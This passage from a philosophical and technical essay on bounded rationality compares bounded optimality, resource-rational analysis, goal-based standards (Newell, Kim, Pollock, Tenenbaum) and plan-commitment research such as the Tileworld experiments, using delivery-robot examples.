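With a faster machine, one program can work for many deadlines. The designer finds a good program for a deadline of 1 second, another for 2 seconds, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the machine runs them in order until time is up. Suppose the deadline turns out to be 10 seconds. The best program for 16 seconds does at least as well as any program could in 10. The original machine would finish that program after at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds, and a machine four times as fast would finish it in less than 8. If there is no deadline but delay steadily reduces the value of the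 result, the program also needs an aspiration level that tells it when to stop.

How much the looser standard requires depends on *k*. A program that needs a machine four times as fast is probably a good design. One that needs a machine a billion times as fast also meets the definition, but nobody could use it.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a particular decision as

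$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( E[u(\text{result})] - E[\text{cost}] \Big)$$

where *H* is the set of heuristics that a human brain can carry out. The cost covers the time and mental resources that the heuristic uses, since the person could have used them for something else. Economists had already studied shoppers who weigh the cost of visiting another shop against the chance of a lower price. Lieder and Griffiths add the cost of thinking about the prices once the shopper has them.

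Their method has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that a mental ability solves.
2. Assume a set of basic mental operations and a cost for each.
3. Work out which algorithm built from these operations gives the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if they are realistic enough.

The researcher solves the problem in step 3, and the person being studied doesn't have to. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and childhood development have usually found a suitable heuristic already. Satisficing can be such a heuristic. They cite Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal in certain problems where information is costly.

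The same approach may explain why people in Simon's guessing task guessed X about 70 per cent of the time, matching its frequency, instead of always guessing X. Lieder and Griffiths describe a similar pattern in choices between two uncertain rewards, and report that Vul and colleagues calculated how many outcomes a person should imagine before each choice. Someone who imagines one outcome and guesses it is right 58 per cent of the time, as Simon's guessers were. Imagining three outcomes and guessing the most common one raises this to about 61 per cent. But if imagining each outcome takes a second and so does answering, she gets 0.29 right answers a second by imagining one outcome and only 0.15 by imagining three.

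But always answering X without imagining anything would give her 0.7 right answers a second. The explanation works only if something prevents her from using this simpler rule. She might, for example, still be looking for a pattern. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which heuristics the researcher includes in *H*.

Lieder and Griffiths present resource-rational analysis as a "methodological device" for turning assumptions about the mind into precise models, not as a new standard for judging people. They also think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

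### Charging for departures from a default

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, measure the cost of deliberation by how far an agent moves from a default choice. Let *Q(x)* be the probability that the agent would choose option *x* without deliberating, and *P(x)* the probability after deliberating. The agent chooses *P* to maximise

$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

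The first sum is expected utility. The second is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is zero if the agent keeps to its default. The number *α* sets the price of departing from it. The larger *α* is, the cheaper it is to depart. The best choice probabilities are

$$P(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{\sum_{y} Q(y)\,e^{\alpha U(y)}}$$

Suppose there are two options with utilities 1 and 0. The table gives the probability that an agent chooses the better one, first when its default is to pick either with equal probability, then when its default is to pick the better one only 10 per cent of the time.

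| *α* | Default of 50 per cent | Default of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With an even default and *α* = 1, choosing the better option 73 per cent of the time gives an expected utility of 0.73 at a cost of 0.11, which leaves 0.62. Keeping to the default has no cost and leaves 0.50. Always choosing the better option gives a utility of 1 at a cost of 0.69, which leaves 0.31.

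Ortega and colleagues show that an agent can produce these probabilities with a simple random search. It draws an option from its default distribution, always accepts the better one, accepts the worse one with probability *e*^(−*α*), and draws again after a rejection. With an even default and *α* = 1, it accepts the worse option 37 per cent of the times it draws it, and needs about 1.5 draws on average. If the default gives the better option a probability of only 10 per cent and *α* = 5, it needs about 9.4. For larger problems, the number of draws depends on how common the good options are, not on how many options there are. An agent looking for a long straw in a huge pile doesn't have to measure every straw. But it needs to know roughly how long the longest could be, because its acceptance rule compares each option with a target at least as high as the best utility.

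This cost isn't always a good measure of computing time. The formula assigns zero cost to an agent that spends an hour confirming that its default was right, because its choice probabilities haven't changed. It assigns a high cost to an agent that abandons a strong default after a one-second calculation. The formula fits random search fairly well, but a designer who knows how long her robot's algorithms take can use those times instead.

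### Deciding how long to decide

The regress problem is a specific form of Savage's worry about paradox. An agent that weighs the cost of thinking has to decide how long to think, and that decision also takes thought. The delivery robot did best with three seconds of planning, for a net value of 83. If it needs an extra second to work this out, its net value falls to 79, less than the 82 a robot gets by always planning for two seconds.

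Ortega and colleagues argue that, in general, no agent can fully account for its own costs of deliberation. An agent that subtracts a cost *C* from its utility *U* has to maximise *U* − *C*. This is another problem of perfect rationality, usually a harder one, and solving it has a cost that *C* leaves out. In their model, the agent instead tries to maximise *U* until its resources run out. An outside observer can describe the result as a balance between utility and cost, although the agent never calculated one.

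Lipman tries to show that the regress ends. He starts with a list of the agent's possible actions. She is unsure which is best, so he adds every procedure she could use to choose one, such as testing whether a number is prime. She may also be unsure how long each procedure will take, so he adds procedures for choosing a procedure, such as buying a book of algorithms. He continues in this way and proves that the list eventually stops growing. It then contains every way she could improve her choice, and the model represents her uncertainty about each one. She then only has to choose whichever option seems best.

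Usually the list keeps growing at every finite level. A procedure might use one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end, so it doesn't belong to any finite level. Lipman therefore extends the sequence using transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. He also has to assume a limit on how much a single computation can reveal.

Lipman, not the agent, goes through this sequence, to show that economists can consistently model a limited agent as choosing the best procedure. His proof doesn't explain how to construct the final list, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given. This is enough for a consistent model but makes a weak standard of rationality, because anyone who does what seems best to her will meet it, even if she has badly misjudged how hard the calculations are.

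Bounded optimality avoids the regress inside the agent because the designer compares programs before the agent runs. A robot whose program always plans for three seconds never has to decide how long to plan. The designer still has to decide how long to search for a good program. Lieder and Griffiths give evolution and learning the designer's role in people, but accept that these processes are limited too, so people's heuristics won't be perfectly resource-rational.

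Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, treats the regress as one of several related paradoxes and looks for a single solution. Recent work in game theory concerns a different reason to stop thinking. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who all reason endlessly about one another will pick 0. But a player who expects an average of 50 should pick about 33, and one who expects 33 should pick 22. According to the Berlin School of Economics, Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler argue in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* that stopping after a few steps can be rational. A player may stop because her own abilities are limited or because she thinks the other players' are.

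### Can anyone find the best program?

Russell and Subramanian write that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. They could find the best program for the mail sorter because they considered only sequences of ready-made networks. The 40 networks can form about a trillion sequences in order of accuracy, but dynamic programming finds the best one in on the order of a million steps. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve when designers can choose from a wider range of programs.

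The designer can sometimes get close to the best sequence by learning from examples. Suppose she has trained, for each running time, a network whose accuracy is within 0.02 of the best possible, and her estimate of each network's accuracy is off by at most 0.01. Russell and Subramanian prove that the sequence she builds from these networks will be within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the best. This result covers only their simple type of machine and networks that she can train to this standard.

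Unlike the agent, the designer can use a larger computer and search for months, and her one search serves every parcel the robot will ever deliver. She compares the robot's program only with others that its hardware can run, so her approach is consistent with the result that no compact policy can be optimal for partly observed problems in general.

But the ambiguity in "ought implies can" applies here too. A machine can run its best program even if nobody can identify that program, just as the contestant could have said the factors of 82,717 but couldn't find them in time. Bounded optimality is therefore guaranteed to be attainable only in the weaker sense that some available program meets the standard. An assessor may also be unable to tell whether a given robot meets the standard, although she can often show that it doesn't by finding a better program for the same machine.

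The result also depends on which environments the designer lists. If the program will only ever be asked to factor 82,717, the best program just prints the two factors. To reward a program for being good at factoring, the designer has to include many numbers and give them reasonable probabilities.

### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, and adding costs of thinking gives an observer even more freedom. Suppose a robot takes the lift 73 per cent of the time and the ramp otherwise. In their model, this fits a robot with an even default, *α* = 1 and utilities of 1 and 0. It equally fits one with *α* = 2 and utilities of 0.5 and 0, or one that values both routes equally and has a default of 73 per cent. In fact, for any default and any choice probabilities above zero, the observer can set

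$$U(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and the behaviour becomes optimal.

The objection is strongest when researchers infer the costs from the behaviour they want to explain. Resource-rational analysis risks this in its fifth step, where researchers revise the assumed mental operations and costs after a failed prediction. If they can always add another cost, no experiment can count against the claim that people use their resources well.

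Measuring the costs separately makes the claim testable. In one type of experiment, people decide whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and earn as many points as they can in a limited time. Researchers can calculate how much evidence someone should gather before each answer to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that Holmes and Cohen (2014) found that people gather too much. A particular dislike of mistakes could explain this, but that assumption needs support from another task, where the same dislike should have a similar effect. Lieder and Griffiths allow the analysis to end with a mismatch between the calculated optimum and people's behaviour, as long as the researchers have made a reasonable attempt to model people's limits accurately.

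The objection is easier to answer for artificial agents, because the designer knows the processor and the memory, and can fix the utility function and the list of environments before testing any program. If the mail sorter then runs one network when a sequence of networks would have sorted more letters, nobody can excuse it by inventing a cost afterwards.

### Whose utility function?

Accounting for the resources that computation uses answers much of the objection that maximising expected utility is intractable. The mail sorter only has to run the program that sorts letters best on its hardware, not find the best possible reading of every postcode. That program may be hard to find, but the standard no longer requires results that the hardware can't produce.

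Accounting for the cost of thinking does not affect the argument from substantive goals. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, as a description of the problem the designer wants to solve. If she enters the reversed robot's utilities, the same formula selects the program best at getting parcels to the bottom of the lift shaft. Resource-rational analysis and the information-theoretic model also start from a given utility function and provide no way to criticise it.

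A designer who cares only about a goal can set utility to 1 if the agent reaches it and 0 otherwise. The bounded-optimal program is then the one most likely to reach that goal on her machine, so bounded optimality can be combined with a goal-based standard.

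## Setting the standard at the level of goals

Bounded optimality compares the programs that one particular machine can run, so applying it requires knowing the hardware. People judge one another with much less information. If a colleague knows where the restaurant is and has said she will meet us there, we expect her to turn up without needing to know how her brain stores addresses. The computer scientist Allen Newell thought that AI researchers already talk about their programs in the same way. His account suggests a standard of rationality that depends only on what an agent wants, knows and can do.

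### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers can describe the same computer as a set of voltages, as bits moving between registers, or as a program working on symbols. A programmer can predict what a program will do without knowing the wiring. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed a level above the program. At this level, a system is an agent with knowledge, goals, and a body that can carry out certain actions. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. The description leaves out how the agent stores its knowledge and how it reasons.

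Newell connects these parts with a single law, the principle of rationality, under which an agent selects any action it knows will lead to one of its goals. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is to get a parcel to the fourth floor, and it knows the lift goes there. An observer can predict that the robot will take the lift, whether the robot searches a map, looks up the answer in a table or runs a neural network.

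Newell offers the principle as a scientific law that could turn out to be wrong, and compares it with physical laws such as the principle that light takes the quickest path. To use it as a standard, we have to read it as a requirement, so that an agent is irrational if it knows how to reach its goal but doesn't select an action that would.

This change creates a difficulty, because Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. If the robot ignores the lift, the observer can conclude that it didn't know about the lift, so no agent ever violates the principle. The same problem arises with utility functions, since one can be found for any behaviour, and the solution is also the same. The observer has to establish the agent's goals and knowledge independently of the behaviour, for instance from the office's instructions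 and the map in the robot's memory.

### Several actions and several goals

The principle often picks out more than one action, so Newell adds further rules. "Selecting" an action only puts it on a list of candidates. The agent then does something on the list, and no rule requires it to look for the best action. If the lift and the ramp both lead to the fourth floor, both go on the list, because they are equally acceptable for that goal.

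When an agent has two goals, it keeps the actions that serve both, if there are any. Suppose a robot has the goals of delivering a parcel and saving its battery. It could deliver the parcel by taking the lift or the ramp, and save its battery by taking the lift or staying in the dock. Only taking the lift does both, so the robot takes the lift. General goals such as saving effort or money can narrow the options in the same way.

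If an agent has two goals and no action serves both, Newell allows it to have preferences between states of affairs. If it doesn't know whether an action will work, he allows it to use expected values or a rule that minimises the largest possible loss. He notes that game theorists and economists had already developed these additions, but he thinks that no principle, with or without them, always determines what an agent will do.

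Newell's example is Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*. A king has condemned his daughter's lover to open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he will have to marry, whom the princess regards as her main rival. The princess has found out which is which and signals to him to open one of the doors. He opens it, and Stockton ends the story by asking which was behind it. Newell argues that even if we knew everything the princess knew and wanted, we might not be able to tell which door she chose. Her goals conflicted, and nothing guarantees that some higher principle would have resolved the conflict.

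Newell calls this "radical incompleteness". Goals and knowledge may not explain whole ranges of behaviour, and an observer who wants an explanation has to look at the program. A method of prediction can be useful even if it often gives no answer, but a standard with the same gap leaves some choices unassessed. That may be right for the princess, but an office that buys robots will want to know which of two imperfect routes the robots should take.

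### The argument for a standard based on goals

Newell's description suggests an argument for judging agents by their goals:

1. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal.
2. A standard of rationality should apply across mechanisms.
3. Goals and knowledge are what those mechanisms share.
4. So the standard should be stated in terms of goals and knowledge.

The first premise is easy to accept because a person, a search program and a neural network can all try to deliver a parcel, but no description in terms of neurons or code fits all three.

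The second premise depends on what the standard is for. An office comparing robots from two suppliers wants one test for both and may never see the programs, but someone building a robot wants to know which methods of reasoning are good. Pollock takes the builder's approach in *Rational Cognition*, where he treats rationality as the solution to a design problem and asks which procedures an agent should follow. He also expects the constraints of logic and feasibility to leave only one obvious solution to many such problems. If he is right, good agents will share much more than their goals and knowledge. Simon's procedural rationality also assesses how an agent reached its choice, which a standard that applies across mechanisms does not assess.

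The third premise is true but doesn't favour goals over utilities. A utility function also leaves out the mechanism, since two robots with different processors can have the same utilities and probabilities. Expected utility theory was already a standard for the agent function, not the agent program. The argument therefore supports describing agents without their mechanism, but leaves open whether the description should contain goals or utilities.

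Newell replies in a footnote that a formal system of utilities succeeds only by giving the agent a complete set of preferences that directly specifies every choice. In his view, this abandons the attempt to explain the agent's actions by its knowledge of the world. His objection applies to a utility function that rewards a robot for behaving exactly as it does, but not to one that assigns values only to results, such as a parcel delivered on time. In the latter case, the robot still needs to know that the lift is more reliable than the ramp, and if that knowledge changes, its choice changes even though its utilities stay the same.

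A better reason to prefer goals is that observers can usually identify them more easily than utilities. Newell notes that an agent's goals are fairly stable, that an observer can often infer them from behaviour, and that adult humans can sometimes state them. By contrast, few people could state how many minutes of delay they would accept to save 1 per cent of a battery. But goals are easier to identify because they include less information, and they omit the trade-offs an agent needs to know when its goals conflict.

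### Preferences that depend on the question

The philosopher Brian Kim has a different argument for making goals part of the standard. He begins with evidence that people don't have a complete set of ready-made preferences. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, he describes an experiment, published in 1999, in which Fischer and colleagues asked college students to imagine job offers that differed only in salary and holiday.

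| | Annual salary | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | $31,500 | 15 days |
| Job B | $36,500 | 5 days |
| Job C | Student fills this in | 5 days |

In one task, the students chose between A and B, and most preferred B. In another, they saw A and C and filled in the salary for C that would make the two equally attractive. Suppose a student wrote $40,000. Job A is then as good to her as $40,000 with five days' holiday, which is better than job B, so she should prefer A to B. Most students who had chosen B gave salaries that implied a preference for A.

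Psychologists have found similar reversals in many settings, including real bets. The inference from the $40,000 would fail if people sometimes preferred an option that is worse in every respect. Cubitt, Munro and Starmer tested this as an explanation of the reversals and found that it couldn't account for them. Kim concludes, as many psychologists do, that people often construct their preferences while making a decision, and that how the question is asked affects the result.

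This is evidence about how people behave, and a defender of expected utility can answer that the students were irrational. But Kim also thinks theorists have moved too easily from requiring consistent preferences within a decision to requiring consistency among all of a person's beliefs and desires, because they assumed that each decision merely reveals attitudes the person already has. If people construct preferences as they go, the wider requirement needs a separate argument. A theory of rationality also ought to cover how people construct their preferences, as well as whether the finished preferences are consistent.

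### Why Kim rejects coherence across all decisions

The obvious way to defend the wider requirement is to treat every decision as part of one large decision about how to live. Someone who prefers seafood to steak when planning a holiday should then prefer it at lunch too, all else being equal.

Kim objects that decisions can be about anything. A lottery's prize could be a donkey in a blue hat, so a complete set of preferences has to cover owning the donkey. To be ready for every possible decision, a person would have to consider complete descriptions of the world, including where every particle is and whether corn grows on the eastern shore of Lake Winnebago. No human can grasp such a description, let alone compare two.

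He compares this to asking somebody to rank sounds by how much they would startle a dog, when all the sounds are too high for humans to hear. It would be silly to insist that her ranking be consistent, because she can't make the judgements. On this view, the requirement of complete coherence doesn't apply to people, so they don't fail to meet it.

Kim argues that a person can't simply consider the world a piece at a time, because the pieces interact. How much a person wants a higher salary may depend on where the job is, so separate rankings of salaries and locations don't tell her which job to take.

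Limiting the requirement to relevant considerations doesn't help much. A person choosing how to spend a weekend might consider the effects on her family, her work, everyone she might meet, and so on, and each effect could reasonably change her mind. Even a single chess move may require her to consider a vast number of ways the game could continue.

Kim thinks there is no principled way to select the decisions that should cohere. This objection is stronger for people and general-purpose assistants than for machines with a limited job, because the job determines which decisions the machine has to make. For example, a designer can give a delivery robot fixed values for punctuality, battery charge and damage. If the robot's decisions concern only those features, its preferences will be consistent across all its decisions without a complete description of the world.

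### Coherence relative to a goal

Kim's solution is to require consistency only within each decision and only relative to the goal the agent adopts for it. Someone choosing a restaurant may want a cheap meal and consider only the price, or want a quick one and consider only the time.

A goal in Kim's sense can be a condition that she either meets or fails to meet, or it can be a matter of degree, such as running a marathon quickly. The goal determines which of her values count in this decision and how important they are relative to one another.

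Suppose she values both finishing a marathon and her health. These values alone tell her that finishing in good health is better than dropping out with a permanent injury. They don't tell her whether finishing in temporary pain is better than stopping while she feels well. She then adopts the goal of finishing as long as she does herself no lasting damage. Given this goal, she should rank three of the possible results as follows:

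1. Finish in temporary pain.
2. Stop in good health.
3. Finish with a permanent injury.

Ordinary expected utility theory allows any consistent ranking of these results. Kim's theory excludes rankings that don't fit her goal. If she wanted to finish no matter what, it would be irrational for her to stop to avoid mild pain.

The most serious worry is that the theory is too lenient. Kim imagines Steve, who must choose between two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which comes with a guaranteed flogging. If his only goal is to make money, he can be indifferent between them. Kim accepts that Steve is rational in this narrow sense but adds further levels of assessment. At the second level, Steve decides which goal to adopt, and he chooses badly because a goal that included avoiding pain would never leave him worse off by his own standards. At the third level, he decides how to choose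 goals across several decisions.

The same preferences about the job offers can be rational at one level and not at another. A student may have thought about saving when she chose between A and B, and about travel when she filled in the salary. Her preferences fit her goal each time, so she is rational at the first level. Kim thinks she may be rational at the second level too, but at the third she clearly lacks a consistent strategy for evaluating jobs. He leaves open whether it is reasonable to demand one. When experimenters put people through a money pump, the reversals disappear, which he takes to show that people adopt a consistent strategy when they would otherwise lose money.

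Like any other standard, a standard set at the level of goals needs protection against invented explanations. If an observer may guess the goal after seeing the choice, nearly every reversal will count as rational. Kim admits that the students' goals may be hard to identify. An experimenter could assign a goal or ask for one before each task, and then check whether the choices fit it.

The higher levels could also lead to an endless regress, since Steve could always ask how he should choose the goal for choosing goals. Kim doubts that rationality requires him to keep asking. Even if it does, some goals can justify themselves. A man who aims to be a good son may find that being a good son is also a reason to adopt that goal at every higher level. This stops the regress but does not answer the argument from substantive goals, because a man who aims to be a perfect burglar could stop the regress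 in the same way. Kim accepts this kind of result because he still regards instrumental rationality as coherence and only adds goals to the things that must cohere.

### Pollock's case against the best plan

John Pollock reached a similar conclusion about limited decisions from the theory of planning. His *Against Optimality* describes an agent with a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. The agent can carry both at once, but this may damage the truck's springs. If each load is worth 50, each trip costs 2, and the expected damage from carrying both is 10, then carrying both is worth 88 and carrying only one is worth 48. An agent that compares single actions will therefore carry both. But two separate trips are worth 96, so the best choice is a plan of two actions, neither of which looks best on its own.

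Dynamic programming avoids this mistake because it includes the value of what the agent will do next. It would value the first trip with the gold at 96, assuming the silver follows. Pollock expects planning researchers to agree that agents should choose plans. His more important claim is that agents can't choose plans simply by looking for the one with the highest expected value.

Suppose an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 10, and delivering it to office 2 is worth 8. The robot could also recharge its battery after the delivery, which is worth 5 more. Delivering to office 2 and recharging is therefore worth 13, which is more than delivering to office 1 alone, and the two plans compete because only one office needs the copy. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 15, but the robot can usually extend the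 lower-valued plan again with another useful errand. So almost any plan of limited scope has a competing plan with a higher expected value.

Pollock rejects the obvious answer, which is to compare only complete plans that cover everything the agent will ever do. He thinks that no agent in a complicated world can make such plans, and that an agent would have to keep replacing them. A rover on an unfamiliar planet might learn that sand of a certain colour is loose, which makes some of its routes useless. It might also see a sandstorm coming and need a new goal of finding shelter.

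A permanent goal of avoiding all sandstorms wouldn't work as well. If the rover survived a storm without shelter, it could never achieve that goal, and it might stop trying to avoid later storms. The delivery robot's battery goal has the same fault, because a single drop below 20 per cent makes it unachievable. Pollock prefers an agent that adopts a new goal each time a storm approaches.

Instead of looking for the best plan, his agent keeps a single master plan and tries to improve it. This is what he calls locally global planning. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, judges a new plan *P* by what it adds to the expected value of the master plan *M*:

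$$\text{gain}(P) = EV(M + P) - EV(M)$$

If the office robot starts with no plans and adopts "deliver to office 2, then recharge", it gains 13. If it later notices that it could deliver to office 1 instead, it changes that step and gains another 2. It can improve its plans in this way without comparing every possible combination of errands. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock, 2005) describes decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target.

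The master plan only has to be good enough at first, and Pollock acknowledges that this is reminiscent of Simon. But Simon's house seller stops once he has an acceptable offer, whereas Pollock's agent keeps looking for improvements as it learns more.

How well this works depends on which changes the agent considers. Suppose the truck's master plan is to carry both metals in one trip. Switching to a trip with only the gold lowers the plan's value from 88 to 48, so the agent will reject the change. It finds the better plan, a separate trip for each metal, only if it considers both trips at once. An agent that considers only small changes can therefore remain stuck with a plan it could easily have improved.

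Taken as a standard, Pollock's view implies that an agent goes wrong if it ignores a worthwhile improvement it has found. But an agent that never looks for improvements can't break that rule, so the standard also has to require a reasonable amount of searching. Pollock allows that simple comparisons of expected value may be enough for a mail-delivery robot, since its designer can limit the plans it considers, but his argument concerns agents with no fixed list of tasks.

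### Ends that take time

Sergio Tenenbaum objects to starting with preferences. In *Rational Powers in Action II*, he describes decision theory as connecting one momentary state, a preference, with another, a choice. His own extended theory of rationality starts with something a person does over time, such as making a cake.

According to *Rational Powers in Action III*, somebody who is intentionally baking a cake is already pursuing an end, and rationality requires her to pursue sufficient means to it. She has to buy eggs, mix the batter and watch the oven. These actions also take time and have gaps between them, so she can answer the phone while the cake is baking without giving up her end. Whether she is rational need not depend on a choice she makes at any single moment. If she never gets round to buying eggs, she fails to pursue sufficient means to her end, even if each postponement looked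 harmless.

Many ends are also vague. *Précis of Rational Powers in Action* describes human action as the pursuit of ends not fully specified in advance. A woman writing a novel may not know how long it will be or when she will finish. She can still buy paper and set aside her mornings to write without a utility function, which would have to assign a value to every possible length and completion date.

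Tenenbaum's theory has a different purpose from the standards discussed so far. In *Rational Powers in Action I* (2021), he distinguishes principles that guide an agent from principles used only to assess how well it is doing. His theory consists of the first kind, and it leaves open whether a person's basic ends are rational. An office could still use the theory to test a delivery robot, by checking whether the robot is taking steps that would be enough to deliver its parcel. The test would not distinguish this robot from one that takes sufficient steps towards a different end, such as dropping parcels down the lift shaft.

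In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero thinks it is too narrow to make these requirements depend on intentional action. Suppose a man intends to fly to Rome in June and knows he must renew his passport by April, but does nothing about it. He is irrational even though he hasn't started anything that counts as going to Rome. Newell's principle covers this case more easily, since an agent can have a goal before acting on it.

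### Conflict and risk

The main objection to all these views, which Russell and Norvig raised against goal-based agents, is that goals alone don't determine what to do when they conflict or when success is uncertain. An example is the choice between the two routes, where one was better for the parcel and the other for the battery.

Newell accepts much of this. His basic rules don't select either route, because the robot doesn't know that either will lead to its goals. He also lets the agent use preferences and expected values, but expects some conflicts to remain unresolved. A standard that covers risk needs at least part of this addition, because otherwise a robot with a single goal could choose a 1 per cent chance of success over a 90 per cent chance without breaking a rule. Requiring the robot to choose the action most likely to succeed fixes this without any weights, but only when there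 is one goal.

Kim answers that the goal itself settles the conflict. An office could tell its robot to get blood samples upstairs as reliably as possible, and to save battery only when two routes are equally reliable. The robot would then choose the route that is better for punctuality. But the office still has to decide how much the battery matters, which is the same decision it would make by choosing a weight.

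A ranking isn't enough to deal with risk either. Suppose the marathon runner has a 90 per cent chance of finishing in temporary pain and a 10 per cent chance of finishing with a permanent injury. If the first result has utility 1 and the second has utility 0, starting the race has an expected utility of 0.9. She should run if staying at home in good health has utility 0.8, but not if it has utility 0.95. Both numbers fit the ranking her goal gave her. Kim keeps expected utility within each decision, so his runner can use these numbers, but she has to get them from something other than the ranking.

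In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, Pollock's agent also uses numbers, since it evaluates plans by their expected values. The master plan's expected value determines how much a punctual parcel is worth compared with a full battery. Pollock therefore has a full answer to conflict and risk, but it is the same one that expected utility theory already gave. His main disagreement with the usual theory is that his agent does not search for the plan with the highest expected value.

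Tenenbaum depends less on such comparisons. His agent has to keep her ends consistent, so if she can't finish the novel by June and also take a second job, she has to give up or revise one of them. Because her ends are vague, she can often revise them slightly, for instance by finishing the novel in September. The requirement doesn't determine which end she should revise, and a rule about sufficient means doesn't settle what she should do when every available means might fail. Any full answer has to go beyond the simple rule that applies to the cake, and Tenenbaum gives a separate chapter of *Rational Powers in Action* to actions, preferences and risk.

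Goals sometimes don't need numerical weights, for example when one action serves every goal, or when the agent has only one goal and has to maximise the chance of achieving it. Otherwise, someone has to supply weights or accept that more than one choice is rational.

### What an agent knows and what it can work out

A standard based on goals and knowledge still faces the objection about computation. At Newell's level, an agent that knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. By this standard, the contestant who had ten seconds to factor 82,717 counts as knowing the answer, so she violated the principle of rationality by staying silent. Anyone who knows the rules of chess likewise counts as knowing every winning move.

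Newell is aware of this and replies that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It works well for predicting that somebody can find the bedroom in her own house, but badly for predicting whether she will remember a telephone number she has just looked up, or what she will conclude after a few minutes with a new set of axioms. To make better predictions, an observer has to add facts about memory and processing, and Newell says such mixed descriptions are often better than pure ones.

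He summarises the missing part as "Representation = Knowledge + Access". Suppose two robots have the same map of a building, stored as a list of rooms, but only the first robot's list is in numerical order. They have the same knowledge, but the second takes longer to find room 412. A description in terms of goals and knowledge does not distinguish between them. If the second robot delivers a parcel late because it was still searching, only a description that includes how long access takes can explain the delay.

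Kim lets an agent ignore whatever its goal makes irrelevant, which shortens the list of results it has to compare but doesn't always make the decision easy. For example, a chess player whose only goal is to win has just two results to compare, winning and not winning, but she still can't calculate which move wins. Pollock's agent always has some master plan to follow, so it can act at any time, but the plan it has when time runs out isn't guaranteed to be a good one.

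To judge agents with limited computation fairly, an assessor has to include those limits in the description of the agent, as bounded optimality does when utility depends only on whether the agent reaches its goal.

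## How artificial agents have been tested against their goals

Since at least 1990, AI researchers have tested how well agents with limited computation achieve their goals. In early experiments, they put a simulated robot on a grid and varied how often it stopped to reconsider its plan. Today they mostly give an AI system a long list of tasks and count how many it completes.

### Commitment to a plan

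The world can change while an agent is still working out what to do. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, proposed that an agent with limited resources should therefore commit to its plans. (Martha Pollack is not John Pollock, who argued against looking for the best plan.) For example, someone who has decided to go to a meeting works out how to get there and ignores options that would make her miss it, instead of reconsidering her whole afternoon every few minutes.

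In their design, a filter drops new options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter saves computation only if it uses much less than deliberation does, so it may be a rough check that makes some mistakes. A second mechanism, the override, makes the agent reconsider its plan if a conflicting option looks important enough. The designer has to decide how sensitive to make the override, because an agent that reconsiders at every surprise gains little from having plans, and one that hardly ever reconsiders misses things that matter.

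One example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube and brings a new tube along.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | Deliberation costs more than it gains |
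| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Deliberation gains nothing |
| A different spare tube, worse than Rosie's | Carries on | Saves pointless deliberation |
| A slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | Carries on | Misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important work | Carries on | Saves more than it loses |

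In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube but would have chosen the better one after thinking it over. Bratman and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in the design, because the better tube's advantage wouldn't have justified the thinking needed to choose it.

No override can get every case right. An agent that reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change would have to know the result of its deliberation in advance, and it could then switch plans without deliberating. The designer can only look for a setting that does well overall. If tubes are expensive, for example, Rosie should usually reconsider before using one, even though this will sometimes waste time.

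### The Tileworld experiments

To find out which settings do well, researchers needed to control how fast the agent's world changed. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot on a grid where objects appear and disappear unpredictably. The robot earns points by carrying tiles to holes and filling them. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for controlling deliberation to depend largely on the environment.

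Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld in which the agent only had to reach a hole before it vanished. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points the agent earned, and varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. They compared bold agents, which carried out a whole plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every step.

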